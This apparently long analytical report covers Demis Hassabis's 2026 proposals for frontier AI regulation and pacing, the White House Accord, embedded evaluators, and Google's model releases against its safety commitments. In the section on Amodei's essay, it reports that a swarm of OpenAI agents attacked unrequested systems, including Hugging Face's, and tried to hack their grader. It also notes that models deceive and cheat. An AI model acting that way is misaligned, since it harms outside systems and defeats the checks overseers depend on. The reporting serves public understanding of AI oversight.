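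The plan also has no penalties in its voluntary stage, and Hassabis sets no deadline for making the test compulsory. A compulsory test would carry one obvious penalty, exclusion from the US market. Soares complained that the body would evaluate whether models are dangerous without any plan for what to do when they are. That is a little unfair, since dangerous models could be kept off the market once the test is compulsory, but it is accurate for the voluntary stage and for any model a lab never intends to sell.

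The gap around internal use may be the most serious, given Hassabis's fears. A lab would probably use a self-improving system on its own research long before selling it, if it sold it at all. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that outside testers currently get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. They propose putting access to undeployed models in the same multiyear contracts as the labs' funding commitments, so that a lab couldn't quietly withdraw either.

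The plan also offers little route from an American body to a global one. Hassabis hoped that the framework would "spur the international community" to reach a consensus, but his only leverage is the American market, as ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* noted. That leverage may be greater than it sounds. Kahn observes that many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration, and an AI body with strict standards could gain similar influence. But Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan to resist an American body funded by industry, and recommend reserving seats for allied governments from the start. Britain has meanwhile begun its own work. In October, its AI Security Institute announced plans in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to develop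 technical best practice with the labs, which could later inform formal standards.

The comparison with the IAEA shows how far Hassabis had narrowed his ambitions. The standards body would wait for companies to bring it models, whereas the IAEA sends out inspectors. Unlike the IAEA, it could keep a product out of the world's richest market. This would give it strong leverage over companies that want American customers but almost none over an army. Kahn gives the example of a government that builds a powerful model for its own military, which could endanger people everywhere without ever being sold.

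### The plans from OpenAI and Anthropic

Altman and Amodei had published their own proposals in the five weeks before Hassabis's essay. All three wanted outside testing before release, American leadership, and rules aimed only at the most capable models, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. They differed mainly on who should have final authority.

| Proposal | Model | Who would run it | Main power |
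|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | FINRA | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews at first, possibly a compulsory pass later |
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft | Federal agency | Blocking a release from the first day |
| Altman | IAEA | US-led international forum | Certifying countries and companies, with access to models and markets as leverage |

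Amodei's agency would be the strictest on American companies, and Altman's forum would have the widest international reach. Hassabis's body is the easiest to start, because its first stage needs only a few willing labs. Oddly, it was Altman who proposed a body like the IAEA in 2026, though Hassabis had been talking about one since 2023. Hassabis may have concluded that an American body was the most he could get.

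### The reception

Rivals who rarely agree praised the essay. Altman called it "thoughtful", and so did Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI partly because he feared that Google would control very powerful AI. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, called it "important". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent" and wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) attributed some of the praise to Hassabis himself, a Nobel laureate in London who had largely stayed out of Silicon Valley's feuds.

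Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and an opponent of anything like a licensing regime, saw merit in the idea, which he thought was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, along with independent audits. Both men could accept the plan only because Hassabis had left the change from voluntary to mandatory vague. If he had set a date for it, he would probably have lost the support of one of them.

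Many people who worry about extinction thought the plan was better than nothing but far too small for the danger Hassabis described. The AI governance researcher Aaron Scher argued that a technology ten times as consequential as the Industrial Revolution and only a few years away called for a halt, not voluntary standards. He also doubted that the body could verify or enforce a slowdown. The campaigner Connor Leahy wanted to prohibit superintelligence, not "give industry regulatory power". Their objection is persuasive if catastrophe is as likely as they think, but Hassabis has never given a probability of his own against which to judge his plan.

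Martin Peers of The Information listed the compliments and concluded that they "won't get us far". His doubt was reasonable, since people had endorsed only an essay and no lab had yet handed over a model because of it.

### Would the labs be regulating themselves?

People who warn of regulatory capture usually mean either that the body might be lenient with the companies that fund it, or that it might write rules those companies can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't.

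FINRA's record supports the fear of leniency. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring brokerage firms over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, says its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, found at least 13 that it thought should have been labeled, Kahn reports.

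Nguyen and colleagues draw a closer parallel with credit-rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies whose debt they rated. That arrangement badly damaged public trust in the agencies during the 2008 financial crisis. An AI lab might get a similar result without bribing or threatening anyone, because testers who hope to work at the lab, and whose budget depends on it, have reasons to give it the benefit of the doubt.

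The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected on principle. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accepts that the labs' expertise should inform the rules but says those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". It adds that developers had gone back on safety commitments over the previous year.

Hassabis had partly anticipated this. A majority-independent board and held-out tests would both limit the labs' influence, and federal oversight would give the public somebody to appeal to. These safeguards are reasonable, but the example of FINRA shows that they may not be enough, since it also has more public governors than industry ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can develop their own conflicts of interest over time. They would instead divide the work, with neutral funding for writing the standards,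 lab funding for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions doing the evaluations. This seems better than an independent board alone, since nobody who decides what "safe" means would depend on a lab for money.

A government regulator would have problems of its own. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the obvious federal candidate, lost its director in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argued for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator under White House control. An agency whose policies change with each president could be as unreliable as one that the labs fund, although Congress could protect an agency from such changes.

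The danger to smaller competitors looks less serious, at least at first. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, and most startups don't, but Hassabis exempts models below the frontier. A startup would face the tests only once it had built one of the best models in the world, which usually takes a lot of money. Open-source developers who reach the frontier have a stronger objection, because they can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a cautious tester might never pass their models. That may be right for a model that can help make a pathogen, but it would also remove some of Google's competition.

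### What had come of it by December 2026

Within a week of the essay, the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Bloomberg's reporters wrote in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) that the plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and labs tired of improvised orders. The SEC was a practical choice because, as Kahn notes, no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organization. But AI models are not securities, so a compulsory test would presumably have needed a new law.

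Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled after failing to win enough support inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that, later that month, the three companies were tentatively calling it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body would have no government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors.

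Without federal oversight, the labs' version is much weaker. Oversight was Hassabis's best reply to the charge that the labs would be regulating themselves, and only a government can make unwilling labs take a test. It would also have helped with a slowdown, because rivals who privately agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. The critics who called the July plan too weak were therefore objecting to a stronger version than the one the labs set out to build.

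On 29 September Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on internal controls and independent audits. Trump told reporters that the companies would "be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

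Hassabis had wanted his standards body to be running before the end of 2026. By late September, the three labs were aiming to open the new Authority by the end of the year or in early 2027, and it does not appear to have opened by the start of December. Its founders had not said what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

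## The September 2026 endorsement of a slower pace

Hassabis's July plan mentioned a coordinated slowdown in only half a sentence. On 12 September 2026 he publicly backed an essay by Amodei devoted entirely to slowing down. By then people in the field were using the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. The term came from a letter that employees of the frontier labs had signed in July. Amodei used it in his title, so the two documents are easy to confuse, but their requests and supporters differ.

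### The employees' letter

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, so that a slowdown would be possible if needed, but they didn't call for one yet.

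Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, was its most senior employee among the prominent signatories. Anca Dragan, Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment, also signed, as did the research scientists Laura Weidinger and Stephanie Chan. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, commented that even after three years of testing what AI can do, he had found the recent pace "a shock". The organisers give only a combined total for all the companies, so the number of signatories from Google DeepMind is not available from them.

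More senior people signed from other labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Hassabis, Legg, Ibrahim and Kavukcuoglu are not among the 20 names at the head of the list, and Hassabis would very likely be there if he had signed. Chan nevertheless cited Hassabis in her comment as one of the AI leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down.

The request was addressed to the government, so signing it committed no company to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but said he would also like labs to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

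### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

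He proposed three steps, which could overlap. First, every frontier lab would give embedded outside evaluators continuing access, close to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

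The order reflects how many people have to agree, and it also puts verification first. Evaluators working inside a lab might be able to tell how fast it is training its next model, which the testers in Hassabis's July plan could not do.

Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind since the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He thought a pause then would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models deceive and cheat, so he thought even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a better argument for delay than Hassabis has usually given, because Amodei specifies what researchers would do with the time.

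### Four leaders in nine hours

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. Musk, who runs the lab xAI, quoted it an hour later and wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Hassabis replied at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward". He added that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct" and called this a "critical moment".

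Hassabis didn't say which details he meant. He may have been thinking of the second step, which could break antitrust law, or the third, which nobody knows how to verify. Both need working through. The first step needs much less work, since a lab can invite evaluators in by itself. Hassabis didn't say whether Google would do so.

Musk's reply was even shorter and also contained no promises. Altman, by contrast, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI could address AI safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

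Altman was also more willing than Hassabis to discuss trade-offs. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he wrote that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that monitoring and formal safety arguments were expensive but worth it. Hassabis's post leaves open whether Google would sacrifice a great deal or nothing.

Still, the post shows some change in Hassabis's position. At Davos in January, he said that a pause by the West alone would be no use. Amodei's plan starts with one company, then extends to the democracies and finally to the rest of the world. If Hassabis thinks that direction is correct, he must now see some value in partial action. The change may be smaller than it looks, because in January he was talking about a full pause, and pacing is a less drastic measure.

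Hassabis and Amodei also disagree about pausing. Hassabis has backed a pause, but only if every company and country joins. Amodei wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). He backs a weaker measure and has begun on it alone.

All four men had political reasons to speak up. The congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. That could explain the timing of Hassabis's reply, though he had been saying since January that he wished for a slower pace, when no such crackdown was in sight.

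### The objections

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News reported that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. But three senior people at Meta had signed the July letter, including Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, who wrote that AI might be progressing faster than society was ready for.

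Sacks suspected a trick, and late on the night of 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". The dare is a fair test of sincerity, for Google as well, but an imperfect one, because a sincere leader caught in a race may still refuse to slow down alone. Inviting evaluators in is a better test, since a lab would give up some secrecy and convenience but not its place in the race.

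Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected from the other side. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asked why the competitors should control the pace. He noted that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement among the leading labs might suit whichever lab was ahead, and the same doubt applies to Google, which would help write any common standards. Karpf's objection is a good reason to want governments in charge of the second step, but it is weaker against the first, where outsiders do the checking.

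### China

The most common objection was that slowing down would let China catch up. Sacks and other influential figures in Silicon Valley raised it throughout the day on 12 September, and Berkowitz observed that nobody in China seemed to be having similar second thoughts.

Amodei had already conceded much of this. He wrote that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. A slowdown within that lead would be acceptable, but if American labs slowed down by more, Chinese projects would overtake them and create a serious risk to national security.

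The size of the lead therefore matters. If it was still six months, as Hassabis had suggested in January, and Chinese labs kept up their speed, American labs could take 18 months to make one year's progress, by which point their lead would be gone. Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety research, so a six-month lead would provide at most half of that extra time.

The rest would have to come from a longer lead or from Chinese cooperation, and Amodei wants to pursue both. He supports American limits on exports of advanced chips, which would slow Chinese labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The lead may also last longer than the simple calculation implies, because any Chinese labs that mostly follow the frontier will slow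 down somewhat when the leaders do.

Amodei ranked possible cooperation agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. Hassabis hopes his own American standards body will lead to roughly that arrangement. A speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Amodei compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

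The comparison fits the aim better than the verification. Satellites could photograph missile silos, but they can't show what a model is doing inside a data center. A government that suspected cheating might also have only weeks to respond if self-improvement was as fast as Amodei fears. By November, the White House had taken a modest first step toward cooperation by starting to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

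### The White House Accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Hassabis's reply, Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for Google at the White House. The document is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its title uses "super intelligence" because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence". Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the other five companies, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

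The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls would monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. They would cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team would check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
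- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors would receive reports from all of these people and make sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord is voluntary for now, though Trump called it "morally binding".

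For Google, the last two layers matter most. A board committee, presumably at Alphabet, would hear about safety problems from people other than the managers who want to launch a product, and an outside assessor would give the committee a second opinion. These checks would be useful, and the controls would apply while a model is still in training, a stage that Hassabis's July plan largely left out. But a company could implement all four layers while developing AI as fast as it liked. Zuckerberg, who had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, could therefore sign without changing his mind. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that he spoke at the White House about the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended.

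Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks was much happier, and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. He had dared two of them to slow down, then applauded when they agreed to audits. Either he had forgotten his challenge or he had never meant it very seriously.

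Pichai's signature is the clearest evidence of Google's official position in the weeks after the essay. Altman and Musk answered Amodei publicly, but Pichai does not appear to have done so. Hassabis's post can't be assumed to represent the views of Pichai or of Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over running the lab day to day five weeks before the post.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's promise was the easiest to check because it involved outsiders working in its building. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

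OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but pointed out that they get access to only "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo, for example, has a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove findings just because they are unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

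OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge to the weaker accord. This is a warning about Google, which has signed only the accord. The accord requires "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and an auditor who visits occasionally and reads selected documents would arguably meet that requirement. Amodei's evaluators, by contrast, would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

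In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including Hinton and Brundage, set out what proper embedding would involve. They wanted evaluators to control what they publish, to have funding that doesn't depend on flattering results, and to have the same access as highly privileged employees. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluating organizations and protect them from lawsuits and other retaliation. OpenAI's arrangement meets the condition on the number of organizations but not the one on access.

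The signatories said they were encouraged that frontier companies were calling for embedded evaluators, and cited Hassabis's post as one of the calls. This was a generous reading, because his post approves the direction of an essay whose first step is embedded evaluators but doesn't mention them itself. Google does not appear to have promised them either. In mid-September, ABC News listed only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to the idea.

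The DeepMind Institute, which opened four days after Hassabis's reply, published an essay by Shah and Dragan on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. This would help evaluators, who have a much better chance of catching a model misbehaving if they can read its reasoning. But outside evaluators at Google would still need permission to read the reasoning of models the company hasn't released.

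Amodei gave more detail on pacing in his November essay. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing itself. He wanted American states to still be able to pass stricter rules in most areas, and AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. These are some of the details that Hassabis had said needed working through. His September post can't count as support for them because he wrote it two months before the essay.

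On 1 December Hassabis supported the British prime minister's call for AI governance. That fits his long-standing view that governments have to be involved, but he was again backing someone else's proposal. Google could let outside evaluators work at Google DeepMind without a new law or anyone else's agreement.

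## Google's releases compared with its safety promises

Hassabis told Chang at Davos that people should judge AI companies by their actions. Google's releases and the safety documents it publishes with them are the actions outsiders can check most easily. Since spring 2025, Google has become much better at publishing those documents on time, but it has not slowed its releases.

### How fast Google releases models

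Google released its first chatbot, Bard, in March 2023 and launched Gemini that December, according to the AI Agent Index's *Gemini*. Its main releases since then have been very unevenly spaced.

| Model | Release | Time since previous model | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | March 2023 | | None listed |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | 9 months | Undated |
| Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | 2 months | Undated |
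| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 10 months | 15 April 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 3 months | 16 April 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 8 months | 18 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 3 months | 19 February 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (selected partners), 13 October (public) | 7 months | 13 October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 (selected partners), 10 November (public) | 4 weeks | None listed by 5 November |
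| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | 2 weeks | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 6 days | Unclear |

Most of the card dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists when each card was last updated, so some cards may have first appeared earlier. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is when its first card appeared.

Google has released successive generations of Gemini at slightly shorter intervals. Gemini 2.0 came 12 months after 1.0, Gemini 3 came 11 months after 2.0, and Gemini 4 came ten and a half months after Gemini 3.

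Releases of the smaller models have sped up much more. Going by the dates on their model cards, Google released version 3.6 of Flash, its cheaper line, nine weeks after 3.5. Version 3.7 followed in just over three weeks, and 3.8 in just under three. All three updates came after Hassabis's July essay, in which he complained that the field was not giving itself enough time.

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model in *Gemini 4 Argon*, 18 days after Hassabis endorsed a slower pace. Four weeks later, he announced a stronger model in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. He then announced two cheaper models in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, bringing the total to four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks.

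Counting releases is a crude measure, because a cheaper version of an existing Google model may add little to the dangers Hassabis describes. Carbon matters more because Google called it the company's strongest model and advertised its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity", one of the abilities Hassabis worries about. Google therefore surpassed its own best model twice in a month, just after Hassabis had agreed that frontier development should slow down.

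The timing is weak evidence of hypocrisy. Google must have trained Argon largely before September, since Hassabis mentioned Gemini 4 by name in his note to staff on 5 August. Google was also catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a lab that is behind does not by itself determine how fast the field moves. But catching up puts pressure on the labs ahead, and nothing in the dates suggests that any of his warnings led Google to hold back a model.

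A mistake would also affect more people than before. Google counted more than 400 million monthly users of the Gemini app in May 2025, more than 650 million that October and more than 750 million by early 2026.

### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out

The seven-month gap before Argon looks like the best evidence that Google can be patient. Pichai said in May 2026 that the next major model would come in June, and most people expected it to be Gemini 3.5 Pro. Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*).

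The known reasons have little to do with safety. Axios reported in July that poor morale at Google DeepMind was part of the cause. Nolan reported in August that Gemini had also lost senior people, including its co-lead Noam Shazeer, who went to OpenAI. That month, Pichai wrote to staff about the change of leadership and said "We have to accelerate all this work", according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. He probably would not have written that if he were holding a model back because it was dangerous.

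Google would also have had good reason to mention a safety problem if it had found one, because by late September delaying a release over safety was almost respectable. OpenAI had just said it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra over security issues, and Mills suggested that people might therefore judge Google's extra time less harshly. Google may still have had a private safety concern, or been nervous about the US government, which had frozen Anthropic's best models in June. But trouble inside the organisation is enough to explain the delay.

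The delay is still useful evidence about the race. Google missed its target by more than three months and remained one of the leading labs. The delay did hurt the company, since researchers left and outsiders dismissed its chances, though some of those departures helped cause the delay rather than resulting from it. If Google could keep its position through an accidental delay of that length, it could probably do the same through a deliberate one of a few weeks.

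### What Google promised

Google made its first big safety promise at the White House in July 2023, together with six other AI companies. They agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to publish reports on the safety tests and limitations of significant new models. The promise applied to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies went further by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to:

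- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, using outside evaluations "as appropriate";
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds;
- publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025;
- explain publicly how outsiders such as governments take part in the assessments, if they do.

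The third promise is the strongest anyone at Google has made because, on paper, it commits the company to pausing development as well as release, regardless of what rivals do. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it decides whether the promise ever applies.

Google's thresholds are in its Frontier Safety Framework, of which Google DeepMind has published four versions. The framework centers on critical capability levels, which are abilities that could make a model severely dangerous unless the developer adds safeguards.

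| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Tests for critical levels in autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Formal approval before general availability if a model reaches a critical level |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A critical level for harmful manipulation; reviews of some large-scale internal use |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | "Tracked" capability levels alongside the critical ones |

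In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, Google agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. It met that deadline, publishing the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the commitments and the second a week before the summit.

Suppose Google's tests show that a new model could greatly help someone attack a power grid. Google first has to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and watching for suspicious accounts. Its staff then write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company must approve the safety case before the model can go on general sale. If the tests put the model below the critical level, Google can release it without a safety case.

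Google writes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says outsiders take part "where required or appropriate". In his July plan, Hassabis proposed that a separate body eventually decide whether a model passes, which suggests he doesn't think a framework like Google's is enough.

The reviews of internal use go beyond the July plan, which doesn't cover that stage. They apply when a model reaches the more advanced critical levels for AI research.

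### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google called the model its most capable yet and said that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", as Fortune (2025) reported. These claims made it hard to argue that the model was not capable enough to fall under the 2023 promise.

Google argued instead that it had not properly released the model. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development and later organised a protest letter about the case. On 9 April Google told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release, but didn't answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part.

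Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) first appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was six pages long and didn't mention outside testing. In the introduction, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card meager and worrisome. Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to accuse the company of breaking its commitments.

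On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. By 9 May it had removed the promise of a dangerous-capability report from the introduction to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*. It published the full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), on 17 June, 12 weeks after the public first got access to the model. PauseAI complained in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that none of the documents published by then named the testers.

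In late August, 60 British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, signed PauseAI's open letter to Hassabis, which accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the governments and other outsiders who test each model, with dates.

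Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and finally named some testers, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. But Google had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

Google has a better defense on testing than on openness. Under the Seoul text, companies need outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and don't have to use the British institute. Google could keep that promise with private testers, or arguably with none. But it had also promised to explain whether and how outsiders take part. It could have done so in one sentence in April but took almost five months. Its record on the 2023 promise is also poor, although that promise set no deadline and Google eventually published a report.

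Calling the model "experimental" was the most worrying part of the defense, because the label doesn't affect whether a model can help someone with a cyberattack. Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, then in force, required approval of a dangerous model only before "general availability", which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached in June. Google could in principle have given a dangerous model to millions of people before anyone had to approve it. When Google announced version 3.0 that September, it referred to reviews before "external launches", which closes most of the gap.

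### Later reports and outside grades

Google did better with its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a model card on the day of release and a separate safety report that month. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also describes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Mowshowitz welcomed the improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro but was still disappointed that Google did not name the outside testers, as the parliamentarians had asked it to do less than three months earlier.

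Google also published a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the day of its release. For the model's known limitations, safety policies and method of evaluation, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. That is reasonable for policies, which may not have changed, but less so for limitations, because a new model can fail in new ways. When Google said in 2025 that it would publish a full safety report only "once per model family", Bankston similarly pointed out that a modified version of a model can behave very differently from the original.

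The best-known outside grades come from the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and so is not a neutral judge. The institute collects public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of independent experts grades the companies. In the December 2025 edition, eight experts used 35 indicators in six areas. They gave Google DeepMind a C, up from a C- that summer, while Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping much more capable AI under control.

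One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what companies test for and which version of a model they test. The institute noted that Anthropic, one of the top-graded companies, ran its final tests on the version it released but did not test for chemical risks, which its own critics would consider a basic danger. The institute judged Google on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the worst documentation, in the month that Google replaced it. The C is therefore a fair grade for Google's conduct in 2025, but it is not a good basis for judging Gemini 4.

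Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades openness, not safety, by checking whether companies disclose particular facts. Its *Google Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gave Google a zero for not disclosing what it pays for licensed training data. Google also declined to name its main sources of new human-written data, "for safety and security reasons". Withholding the list may have some safety benefit, since it could help someone plant harmful text in those sources. But secrecy also protects Google from competitors and copyright lawyers, and an outsider can't tell which reason matters more.

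### Gemini 4 and Hassabis's own standards

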